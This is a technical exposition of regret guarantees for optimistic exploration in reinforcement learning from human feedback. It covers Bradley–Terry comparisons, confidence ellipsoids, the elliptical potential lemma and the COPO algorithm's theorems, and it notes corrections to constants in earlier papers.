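# Optimistic exploration in reinforcement learning from human feedback: guarantees under a linear reward and their reach to neural language models

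## The learning problem: comparisons, a linear reward and regret

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A learning algorithm infers a numerical score, the reward, that would explain their choices, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good answer or score one. Comparisons are still expensive, and much of the theory of RLHF concerns how few are needed.

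Annotators compare only the responses they are shown, so a model that samples only its most likely answers yields little information about the others. One remedy is an exploration bonus, which is added to the estimated reward to favour responses whose reward the data leave uncertain. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem for such a bonus. If the reward is linear in known features, the total shortfall against the best policy grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The paper then adapts the bonus to language models, where the theorem's assumptions are much harder to meet.

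### Comparisons and the reward behind them

The theory models training as a series of rounds. In each round, a prompt x is drawn from a fixed distribution, the learner shows an annotator two responses, y₁ and y₂, and the annotator picks the one they prefer. The learner adds this result to its data and updates its policy π, the rule that gives the probability π(y|x) of each response y to a prompt x. In RLHF, the policy is the language model. Most of the theory treats a whole response as a single action.

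Annotators are noisy, so the theory needs a model of how they choose. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Each response has a true reward r⋆(x,y), and only the difference between two rewards matters:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r⋆(x,y₁) − r⋆(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. When the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 5 gives it 99.3%. The curve then flattens so much that a difference of 6 gives only 99.8%, so comparing two very unequal responses reveals little about how unequal they are.

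Under this model, adding to the reward any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes no preference probability, so comparisons cannot determine that quantity. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding it does not change the best policy either, so a learner does not need to recover it.

The linear assumption sets the reward to r⋆(x,y) = ⟨θ⋆, φ(x,y)⟩, the inner product of an unknown vector θ⋆ and a feature vector φ(x,y), each with d entries. The learner knows the feature map φ, which stays fixed throughout. The standard version also assumes that φ(x,y) has length at most 1 and θ⋆ has length at most B. For a language model, Bai and colleagues suggest treating φ as the network's last hidden state, the vector it computes from the full prompt and response just before its output layer. Practical reward models do apply a linear layer to such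 a vector, but training usually changes the earlier layers as well, so φ does not stay fixed.

What the assumption buys is generalisation. The learner has d numbers to find instead of a separate value for every possible response, and each comparison is a noisy measurement of θ⋆ along one direction, the feature difference φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂). Maximum-likelihood estimation picks the θ that makes the observed choices most probable. Writing y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser of each pair, it minimises

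ℓ(θ) = −Σ log σ(⟨θ, φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l)⟩).

Fitting a linear reward to comparisons is logistic regression with feature differences as inputs. If no compared pair differs along some direction in feature space, the loss is flat in that direction and the data do not determine the estimate there.

### The objective and its solution

RLHF does not maximise the reward alone. It also penalises the policy for departing from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before RLHF:

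J(π) = E[r⋆(x,y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))].

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π, and the weight β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the learned reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

For any reward r the best policy has a closed form:

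π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

This holds because, for a fixed prompt x, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at most zero, with equality only when π = π_r. The solution reweights the reference policy, and does so strongly when β is small. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, cite values of β from 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. At β = 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000.

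Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, puts this closed form into the likelihood. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and takes a great deal of computation to estimate, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model. This leaves a loss in the policy alone, −Σ log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))). Minimising it trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning step. β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward, but the loss does not measure how uncertain that reward is.

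### Fixed data and data collected during learning

In offline RLHF the comparisons form a fixed dataset, gathered before training starts. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that converging to the best policy offline requires a dataset that covers the whole space of prompts and responses, which no real dataset does. The estimated reward matches the true one on responses like those in the data but can be badly wrong elsewhere, and optimisation pushes the policy towards responses whose reward is overestimated. Theorists of the offline setting therefore advise pessimism, which means subtracting the uncertainty from the estimate. In online RLHF the learner collects new comparisons during training and can find out whether an uncertain response is good, so the advice is to add the uncertainty as a bonus instead.

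Practice lies between the two. Xiong and colleagues describe developers who repeat the process weekly, collecting new preferences from crowdworkers on each new model. For Llama 2, Meta started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout. Theorems about online learning more often assume one new comparison per round, or a small batch.

Collecting data online does not solve the coverage problem on its own. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* with an example that has no prompt and two responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 1/2. The reference policy produces A with the tiny probability ε = exp(−c/β), where c is at most 1/8. In each round of online DPO, the learner draws two responses from its current policy, records the preference between them and refits the policy with the DPO loss. This is greedy sampling,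 because the learner collects data from the policy that is optimal for its current estimate, with no exploration bonus.

In the first round both draws are almost certain to be B. A comparison of B with itself contributes log 2 to the loss whatever the policy, so the reference policy remains a minimiser and the next round starts from it again. The chance that A has still not appeared after 1/(2ε) rounds is about 37%. With β = 0.01 and c = 1/8, ε is about 4 in a million and 1/(2ε) is about 134,000 rounds. Until A appears, the policy's objective stays about 3/8 below the best policy's, because switching to A would add β log(1/ε) = 1/8 in KL penalty but raise the reward by 1/2.

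The construction is a worst case. Xie and colleagues tie ε to β so that A is as rare under the reference policy as it can be while still worth reaching, and the proof lets the learner break ties in favour of the reference policy. The data do not favour either choice, and a learner that broke the tie in favour of the untried response would start sampling A at once. An optimistic learner follows that preference as a rule, choosing the policy that looks best under the most favourable reward still compatible with the data.

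### Suboptimality and regret

The suboptimality gap of a single policy is its shortfall on the KL-regularised objective, J(π⋆) − J(π), where π⋆ is the best policy under the true reward. By the rearrangement above, the gap equals β times the average KL divergence from π to π⋆. Regret adds up the gaps of the policies π₁, …, π_T that the learner uses over T rounds:

Regret(T) = Σ_t [J(π⋆) − J(π_t)].

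In the two-response example the regret grows by about 3/8 per round and passes 50,000 before A is likely to turn up.

Definitions of regret differ in whether they count the second response. Work on dueling bandits, the older theory of learning from pairwise choices, usually compares the best option with the average of the two shown. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) also defines a weak regret, which counts only the better of the two. Bai and colleagues, like Li and Yan, count only the policy π_t. If a different policy, the comparison partner, supplies the second response, the quality of that response does not affect the regret, so regret can be low even when annotators see many poor responses.

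Sublinear regret means that the average gap, Regret(T)/T, tends to zero. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011), call this the bare minimum to ask of an algorithm. A regret bound of C√T also gives a rate, because the average gap is then at most C/√T. At least one of the T policies therefore has a gap no larger than C/√T, and halving this guaranteed gap takes four times as many comparisons.

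The bound does not identify which policy is good or guarantee that the last one is. Xie and colleagues' algorithm returns the best policy of the whole sequence, which they suggest finding with validation data. Sublinear regret also allows a learner to keep making bad choices for ever, if they become rare enough. For example, a learner that chose badly only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have regret of order √T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues' statement that sublinear regret implies the learner eventually identifies the best option and selects it consistently is therefore somewhat stronger than the definition supports. Since the gap in any one round is bounded, a bound of C√T carries no information until T is large compared with C². Regret also measures success on the assumed objective, so the guarantee no longer applies as stated if annotators do not follow the Bradley–Terry model or no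 linear function equals their reward.

### From optimistic bandits to duels

Optimism comes from the study of bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a noisy reward for it. Li and Yan trace the principle to Lai and Robbins, who showed in 1985 that the number of times a good algorithm tries each inferior option must grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Some exploration is therefore unavoidable, and the practical problem is choosing which options to explore. Auer's upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm of 2002 scores each option by its average reward plus the width of a confidence interval, and picks the highest score. An option can score highest because its rewards have been high or because the learner has rarely tried it, and trying a rarely tried option narrows its interval. UCB's regret grows logarithmically, the same rate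 as in Lai and Robbins's lower bound.

Keeping a separate confidence interval for each option doesn't help when there are too many options to try each one. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues studied the linear case, in which the expected reward is an inner product with an unknown vector. Their algorithm keeps a confidence set of plausible vectors, and in each round it picks the option and the vector that together give the highest predicted reward. The regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors and does not depend on the number of options. Much of their work went into constructing a confidence set that stays valid even though the algorithm's own choices shape the data. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) summarises the regret of such a method as roughly the sum of the confidence sets' radii over the rounds.

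Replacing the reward with a preference between two options turns this into a contextual dueling bandit, where the context (the prompt, in RLHF) changes from round to round. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, studied this problem with linear scores and sigmoid preferences. They observed that a duel between two options is an ordinary noisy observation of their feature difference, so existing estimation theory applies. The learner still needs a new selection rule, because it must choose two options and learns nothing from comparing identical ones. Their first algorithm keeps every option that, on an optimistic estimate, might beat all the others, then plays the pair whose score difference is most uncertain. Its regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, while the lower bound for any algorithm is of order √(dT).

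Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe the two lines of work that followed. Saha (2021) selects the most informative pair from a set of plausible winners, while Bengs and colleagues (2022) first take the option with the highest estimated reward and then look for a competitive opponent. Both reach regret of order d√T/γ, where the slope constant γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward differences. Because the sigmoid flattens as reward differences grow, 1/γ can be very large. With rewards between −5 and 5, it exceeds 22,000. Ben Yahmed and colleagues' own algorithm, published in September 2026, confines 1/γ to a lower-order term of the bound, and they conclude that preferences are statistically as efficient to learn from as direct rewards. None of these dueling-bandit objectives includes a KL penalty or a reference policy.

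## Measuring what the comparisons leave uncertain

An optimistic learner has to determine which rewards are still plausible given the comparisons so far. In the linear model, the only unknown is the vector θ⋆, and its plausible values form an ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood estimate. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions of feature space where the compared responses have often differed, and wide in the others.

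### From the loss to the ellipsoid

Let zᵢ be the feature difference of the i-th pair, first response minus second in the order shown, and let oᵢ be 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 if not. The logistic loss then has gradient and curvature

∇ℓ(θ) = −Σ (oᵢ − σ(⟨θ, zᵢ⟩)) zᵢ and ∇²ℓ(θ) = Σ σ′(⟨θ, zᵢ⟩) zᵢzᵢᵀ.

At θ = θ⋆, each bracket in the gradient is an answer minus its true probability, so the gradient there is pure noise. The curvature measures how fast the loss rises as θ moves away from the loss's minimum. Each comparison contributes to the curvature in proportion to the sigmoid's slope σ′, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the two rewards are equal. Replacing every slope with the slope constant γ gives a lower bound on the curvature, γ Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ, that does not depend on θ.

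The design matrix V = λI + Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ defines a length, ‖v‖_V = √(vᵀVv). Xiong and colleagues interpret ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²_V, apart from the λ term, as the squared difference between the reward gaps under θ₁ and θ₂, summed over the compared pairs. Two parameters can be far apart in Euclidean distance but close in this length if they give the same reward gap for every pair that annotators have compared.

Now let θ̂ minimise the loss among vectors of length at most B, and let Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆. Since θ⋆ is also in that ball, ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ⋆). Expanding the loss around θ⋆ and using the lower bound on the curvature gives

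(γ/2) Σ ⟨Δ, zᵢ⟩² ≤ −⟨∇ℓ(θ⋆), Δ⟩ ≤ G · ‖Δ‖_V, where G = ‖∇ℓ(θ⋆)‖_{V⁻¹}.

The left side is the least that curvature must add to the loss at θ̂, and the right side is the most that noise can take away. Adding (γ/2)λ‖Δ‖², which is at most 2γλB², to both ends leaves a quadratic inequality in ‖Δ‖_V. Its solution is

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_V ≤ 2G/γ + 2B√λ.

So far this is algebra and holds for any data. Probability enters only through G, the size of the noise.

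Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound G for a fixed list of pairs with independent answers. The expected value of G² is at most ¼ Σ zᵢᵀV⁻¹zᵢ, and that sum never exceeds d, however many comparisons there are. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_V ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB²).

Here C is a universal constant, d is the number of features, δ is the allowed probability of failure, γ is the slope constant, λ is the coefficient of the identity matrix in V, and B is the largest possible length of θ⋆. We write ρ for the right-hand side. The confidence set consists of every θ of length at most B with ‖θ − θ̂‖_V ≤ ρ.

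For any direction v in feature space, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that every θ in the ellipsoid gives a value ⟨θ, v⟩ within ρ‖v‖_{V⁻¹} of the estimate. The factor ‖v‖_{V⁻¹} is the uncertainty width of v. If annotators have made m comparisons along v and none along any other direction, the width is about 1/√m.

Zhu and colleagues divide the design matrix by the number of comparisons n, so in their version γ²n replaces γ² and their λ equals the one here divided by n. The two forms are equivalent as long as λ is converted along with the matrix. In the averaged form, the term λB² does not shrink with more data if λ is fixed, but the λ they suggest shrinks like 1/n.

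### How small the slope constant gets

If features have length at most 1, a feature difference can have length 2, and reward differences run from −2B to 2B. The sigmoid is flattest at the ends of that range, so

γ = 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)).

Bai and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both print the formula with B in place of 2B. Both rely on Zhu and colleagues, who state their lemma with exponent B but use 2B in its proof and in their later theorems. The exponent B would be right if feature differences, rather than features, had length at most 1.

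To see how γ affects the guarantee, suppose annotators compare one pair m times. Even without data, the reward difference is known to lie between −2B and 2B. If we take C = 1 and ignore λ, the confidence interval is narrower than this range only when m exceeds (d + log(1/δ))/(2Bγ)². The last column of the table gives 1/(2Bγ)², the multiplier on d + log(1/δ).

| B | γ with exponent 2B | γ with exponent B, as printed | Comparisons needed, per unit of d + log(1/δ) |
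|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.197 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.045 | 4,600 |
| 5 | 0.000045 | 0.0066 | 4.9 million |

At B = 5, the printed formula gives a bound about 146 times smaller than the proof supports. This does not affect how regret grows with T, because γ does not depend on T.

The factor 1/γ is itself pessimistic. Its derivation uses the flattest possible slope for every comparison when bounding the curvature, but also assumes every answer is as noisy as a coin toss. No pair can have both properties, because a comparison with a flat slope has a predictable answer. In large samples, standard maximum likelihood theory puts the error at most at order √(d/γ), which reduces the factor at B = 5 from 22,000 to 148. The printed exponent gives 150, so the misprinted bound is correct in the large-sample limit, though its proof does not show this. Later algorithms for choosing pairs use the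 same gap in the analysis to avoid exponential dependence on the reward range.

### Why a fixed dataset calls for pessimism

Zhu and colleagues work in the offline setting and use the confidence set to lower estimates. The reason is visible in a decomposition of the shortfall of a learned policy π̂. Let Ĵ be the estimated objective that π̂ maximises. Then

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

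The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximises Ĵ. That leaves the amount by which Ĵ undervalues the best policy plus the amount by which it overvalues the chosen one. Xiong and colleagues point out that overvaluation is hard to control because π̂ and the errors in Ĵ come from the same data.

A pessimistic method sets Ĵ to the lowest value given by any θ in the confidence set. Then Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π̂) with high probability, and the overvaluation disappears. Zhu and colleagues prove that the shortfall is then at most of order ρ times the uncertainty width of the best policy's average features. The dataset therefore only has to cover the best policy.

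They also show that plain maximum likelihood can fail where pessimism succeeds. In a problem with four responses, the policy that is greedy for θ̂ has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n. For datasets that cover the best policy to a given degree, they prove that no method can improve on pessimism's dependence on d and n.

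These results concern only the reward, but Xiong and colleagues extend the upper bound to the KL-regularised objective. In one version of their algorithm, the learner measures features relative to the reference policy's average features. The reference policy then has no uncertainty, so with high probability the learned policy scores at least as well as it does, however poor the data.

An optimistic Ĵ does the reverse: it removes the undervaluation of π⋆ and leaves the overvaluation of π̂, which new comparisons can correct online.

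### Data chosen in the light of earlier answers

An exploring learner picks its next pair after seeing earlier answers, which breaks the independence assumption in Zhu and colleagues' proof. For example, a learner might compare two responses with equal rewards, A and B, and compare them a second time only if A wins. A wins each comparison with probability 1/2, but its expected share of wins in the resulting dataset is 3/8. A has lost in every dataset that contains just one comparison, so the noise no longer has mean zero given the list of pairs. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) states the same condition for a simpler model with Gaussian errors, where the standard formula for the estimate's precision requires the pairs to be fixed independently of the answers.

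A weaker property survives. Given everything that happened before an answer, including the choice of pair, that answer still has noise of mean zero. A running sum of such terms is a martingale. The sum needed here is the gradient at θ⋆, and the matrix that measures its length, V, is random too, because it depends on which pairs the learner chose. Inequalities for this situation are called self-normalised. The one that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved for linear bandits carries over to preferences, because a yes-or-no answer has bounded noise. Writing V_t and G_t for V and G after t comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all t at once,

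G_t² ≤ ½ log(1/δ) + ¼ log(det V_t / det λI) ≤ ½ log(1/δ) + (d/4) log(1 + 4t/(dλ)).

The ratio of determinants records how much the comparisons have shrunk the ellipsoid's volume. Putting this into the algebraic bound above gives a confidence set for dueling feedback that holds however the learner picks its pairs:

‖θ̂_t − θ⋆‖_{V_t} ≤ (1/γ) √(d log(1 + 4t/(dλ)) + 2 log(1/δ)) + 2B√λ.

With d = 10, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons, the first term is about 9.4/γ. The corresponding value for a fixed list of pairs is about 5.2/γ. Choosing pairs adaptively therefore increases this value by less than a factor of two here, and by a factor of order √(log t) in general.

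Bai and colleagues take their confidence set from Zhu and colleagues' lemma and apply it to data collected by earlier optimistic policies, which the lemma does not cover. Xiong and colleagues use the same form of bound online and add a union bound over the T rounds. The union bound accounts for possible failure in any round, but not for the dependence between pairs and answers. The martingale bound fixes this step in both papers but adds a logarithmic factor, which the usual regret notation omits.

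Sharper inequalities use the actual variance of each answer, which in the Bradley–Terry model equals the slope σ′. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) introduced such a bound, called Bernstein-type, and obtained confidence sets that depend less strongly on γ. That bound still grows with d, a drawback when the features are a language model's hidden state with thousands of entries. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) replaces d in the leading term with an effective dimension by tracking the growth of the single number G_t instead of a d-dimensional sum. *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales* (Akhavan, Shidani and Ayoub, 2025) obtains confidence ellipsoids for adaptive logistic regression even with infinitely many features. Their radius depends on how much information the observed data carry.

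Proofs in this area are easy to get slightly wrong. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) corrects a published inequality for ordinary, one-dimensional martingales. The original proof chose a free parameter based on a random quantity, but the parameter has to be fixed before the data arrive. The corrected proof covers a grid of possible values instead, which adds a second logarithmic term.

### Three responses and a network of resistors

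Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so the relevant uncertainty is about pairs of responses. This uncertainty can differ greatly from what counting comparisons would suggest, as a small example shows. Suppose one prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with one-hot features (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), so that θ lists their rewards. Annotators compare A with B 100 times and A with C once. With λ = 0, the rows of the design matrix are (101, −100, −1), (−100, 100, 0) and (−1, 0, 1).

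Every row sums to zero, because adding the same constant to all three rewards changes no preference. The matrix therefore has no ordinary inverse, but a pseudo-inverse does the same job for differences between responses. The uncertainty widths are:

- A–B: √(1/100) = 0.1
- A–C: √1 = 1
- B–C: √(1/100 + 1) ≈ 1.005

No annotator has compared B with C, so the learner has to infer their difference through A, and the squared widths of the two steps add up. B has appeared in 100 comparisons, but its standing relative to C is slightly less certain than A's, which a visit count would not measure.

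The width of a single response is even less useful. A small λ makes the matrix invertible, but each response then has a width of roughly 1/√(3λ). At λ = 0.01, the widths are 5.78 for A, 5.78 for B and 5.81 for C. Nearly all of this is uncertainty about the common constant, which affects no decision. Zhu and colleagues remove it by subtracting a reference vector from every feature vector, and suggest using the most frequent feature vector in the data as the reference. With A as the reference, the widths are 0 for A, 0.1 for B and 1 for C.

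The squared widths can also be read as resistances in an electrical network where each response is a junction and each comparison is a 1-ohm resistor. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) defines the effective resistance between two junctions as the voltage difference when one unit of current enters at one and leaves at the other. This voltage has the same formula as the squared width. The hundred resistors in parallel between A and B have a combined resistance of 0.01 ohms, and the single resistor between A and C has a resistance of 1 ohm. The only route from B to C goes through A, so the resistances along it add to 1.01 ohms. Adding a comparison anywhere in the network can lower effective resistances but cannot raise any of them.

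Han and colleagues show that, when the pairs are fixed in advance, the error of the estimated rewards themselves depends on effective resistance. With many responses, a sufficiently well-connected graph and a bounded range of rewards, the error for a pair is at most of order √(R log N), plus a term that depends on the connectivity of the whole graph. Here R is the pair's effective resistance and N is the number of responses. According to *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023), most earlier results did not give the correct error rates because they relied on the spectral gap, a single number for the connectivity of the graph. In the three-response example, the spectral gap is about 1.5, so every pair's width is at most 1.16. This bound is nearly equal to the actual width for B–C but more than eleven times the actual width for A–B.

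The 1-ohm network leaves out the slope of the sigmoid. It would match the actual precision of the estimates in large samples if each resistor had a resistance of 1/σ′ at the true reward difference, which is 4 ohms for two equally good responses and about 150 ohms if one is better by 5. Because the true differences are unknown, the confidence set uses the same worst-case resistance, 1/γ, for every comparison.

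C has been compared only once, with A, so the unrestricted maximum-likelihood estimate also puts C's reward infinitely far above or below A's, depending on which won. Han and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 result that no finite estimate exists if the responses can be split into two groups and one group won every comparison between them. Here, C forms one of those groups by itself. The limit B on the length of θ keeps the estimate finite, but the estimated difference between A's and C's rewards then depends more on B than on the data.

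The comparison the learner should request next also depends on the network. Another 100 comparisons of A with B would reduce the B–C width only from 1.005 to 1.0025, while one comparison of B with C would reduce both the B–C and A–C widths to 0.71.

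## The optimistic policy and its regret proof

An optimistic learner scores each policy by the highest value that any reward in the confidence set gives it, then picks the policy with the highest score. In the linear model, this score is the estimated objective plus a bonus proportional to an uncertainty width. The proof that this learner has regret of order d√T is short, but it requires the comparisons to reduce the same uncertainty that the bonus measures.

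### From the confidence set to the bonus

A policy's average reward depends only on its average features,

μ(π) = E[φ(x,y)], with x drawn from the prompt distribution and y from π(·|x),

because the average reward under any θ is ⟨θ, μ(π)⟩. In the direction μ(π), the Cauchy–Schwarz bound for the ellipsoid becomes

⟨θ, μ(π)⟩ ≤ ⟨θ̂, μ(π)⟩ + ρ‖μ(π)‖_{V⁻¹}.

The vector θ̂ + ρV⁻¹μ(π)/‖μ(π)‖_{V⁻¹} lies on the surface of the ellipsoid and turns the inequality into an equality. The KL penalty does not involve θ, so the optimistic objective is

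Ĵ(π) = ⟨θ̂, μ(π)⟩ − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))] + ρ‖μ(π)‖_{V⁻¹}.

The last term is the exploration bonus. Bai and colleagues derive the same expression for their algorithm, count-based online preference optimization (COPO). They also require θ to have length at most B and entries that sum to zero. The vector on the surface may violate both conditions, so the formula can exceed the true maximum over their confidence set. The regret proof still holds because it only requires Ĵ(π) to be at least J(π).

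Maximising Ĵ exactly is difficult. For a fixed θ, the best policy is the closed-form reweighting of the reference policy, and its value is β times the average of log Z(x). That value is a convex function of θ, which can have many local maxima on an ellipsoid. The theorems assume the learner finds the highest one. An easier variant adds a separate bonus, ρ‖φ(x,y)‖_{V⁻¹}, to each response's estimated reward and then applies the closed form once. The norm of an average feature vector never exceeds the average norm, so this variant is at least as optimistic, but its guarantee is looser.

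### From optimism to a bound on regret

Suppose that θ⋆ lies in the confidence set in every round, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ when the radius is the martingale bound. Let π_t maximise the objective Ĵ_t built from the first t − 1 comparisons.

Since θ⋆ is one of the candidates in the maximum, Ĵ_t(π) ≥ J(π) for every policy. In particular,

Ĵ_t(π_t) ≥ Ĵ_t(π⋆) ≥ J(π⋆).

The learner therefore has an upper bound on the best achievable value without knowing which policy achieves it. Subtracting J(π_t) from both ends cancels the KL penalty and leaves

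J(π⋆) − J(π_t) ≤ ⟨θ̂ − θ⋆, μ(π_t)⟩ + ρ‖μ(π_t)‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ 2ρ‖μ(π_t)‖_{V⁻¹}.

The gap is at most twice the bonus of the policy the learner uses. Under pessimism, the corresponding bound depends on the width of π⋆, which the learner cannot influence. If an optimistic learner has a large gap, its policy must have a large width, and data from that policy should reduce the width.

The elliptical potential lemma makes this last point precise. Let v_t be the vector whose width bounds the gap in round t, and suppose that the round's comparison adds exactly v_t v_tᵀ to the design matrix. An identity for determinants gives

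det V_t = det V_{t−1} · (1 + ‖v_t‖²_{V_{t−1}⁻¹}).

Taking logarithms and adding up the rounds gives

Σ_t log(1 + ‖v_t‖²_{V_{t−1}⁻¹}) = log(det V_T / det λI).

Suppose each v_t has length at most 2, as a feature difference does, and λ is at least 4. Then every squared width is at most 1, and any number u between 0 and 1 satisfies u ≤ 2 log(1 + u). The trace of V_T is at most dλ + 4T, and for a given trace the determinant is largest when all d eigenvalues are equal. Therefore

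Σ_t ‖v_t‖²_{V_{t−1}⁻¹} ≤ 2 log(det V_T / det λI) ≤ 2d log(1 + 4T/(dλ)).

When the learner explores a direction in which the ellipsoid is wide, the ellipsoid's volume shrinks by a large factor, and the limit on the trace restricts how often that can happen. With d = 10, λ = 4 and 10,000 rounds, the squared widths add up to at most 138, an average of at most 0.014 per round.

*Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* credits the lemma to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. It also gives a version for smaller λ, in which the bound grows by a factor of 4/λ for vectors of length 2. *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (2024) keeps the factor of 2 for any λ by capping each squared width at 1.

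The last step uses Cauchy–Schwarz again, this time over rounds. The sum of T widths is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares, so

Regret(T) ≤ 2ρ √(2dT log(1 + 4T/(dλ))),

where ρ is the radius after T comparisons. Since ρ is of order √d/γ up to logarithms, the regret is of order d√T/γ up to logarithms. One factor of √d comes from the size of the confidence set and the other from the number of directions to explore.

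The constants are large even in a mild case. With d = 10, B = 1, λ = 4 and δ = 0.05, the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 203,000. Keeping the reference policy without training would give regret of at most 20,000 over the same rounds, because that policy incurs no KL penalty and its average reward is at most 2B below the best. The optimistic policy's bound becomes smaller than the no-training bound only after about 3.3 million comparisons.

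### How much room is left for improvement

Lower bounds show that the dependence on d and T is close to the best possible when the learner's objective is the reward alone. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) proves that every algorithm has regret of at least order d√T on some problem with linear rewards and Bradley–Terry comparisons. The construction allows any feature vector of length at most 1 and requires T to be at least 72d²/B².

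A rough calculation explains both the rate and the condition on T. Let every entry of θ⋆ be +Δ or −Δ, with unknown signs. Each feature difference has length at most 2, so over T comparisons the squared differences in a typical coordinate sum to only about T/d. If Δ is about √(d/T), that is too little to determine the entry's sign reliably. The best reward is the length of θ⋆, which is Δ√d, or about d/√T. A learner that gets a constant fraction of the signs wrong loses a constant fraction of this reward each round, so its loss over T rounds is of order d√T. The length of θ⋆ can be at most B, so T must be at least of order d²/B².

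*Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) proves lower bounds on weak regret, which counts only the better of the two responses. The bound is of order d√T if each feature can range up to 1 separately, and √(dT) if the whole feature vector has length at most 1. Li and colleagues attribute the missing √d in the second case to a loose step in the proof. These lower bounds also apply when only π_t's response counts, as in COPO's definition, because that response is never better than the better of the two.

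With a finite number K of responses per prompt, some algorithms achieve regret of order √(dT log K), which is smaller than d√T when log K is less than d. Saha and Gopalan's lower bound of order √(dT) applies to this finite setting. They prove it by turning an ordinary linear bandit problem into a dueling one, so that any good dueling algorithm would also solve the original problem. For a language model, log K grows with the length of the response. With 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, log K exceeds d once responses are longer than about 356 tokens. Algorithms that keep a list of surviving responses become impractical at much shorter lengths.

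The factor 1/γ has much more room for improvement. Li and colleagues prove an upper bound with a factor of e^B instead of the 1/γ in the proof above, which is about e^(2B). *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) goes further with an algorithm whose number of comparisons grows only polynomially with the reward range. *Learning What to Recommend* studies a related problem in which a learner tries one action at a time, sees a yes-or-no outcome and finally recommends an action. It shows that the leading term of the error depends on the sigmoid's slope at the best action rather than on its smallest slope anywhere.

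None of these lower bounds includes a KL penalty, so they do not automatically apply to J.

### COPO's theorems

Bai and colleagues' Theorem 2 is the gap bound from the first half of the proof: with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most 2ρ‖μ(π_t)‖_{V⁻¹}. Once the corrected γ and the martingale radius are in place, the argument for it is sound. Theorem 3 assumes that the learner adds one comparison per round and sets λ = 4. It asserts that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

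Regret(T) ≤ C₁ √T · √((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB²) · √(d log(1 + 4T/(dλ))),

where C₁ is an absolute constant. This has the same order, d√T/γ up to logarithms, as the bound above.

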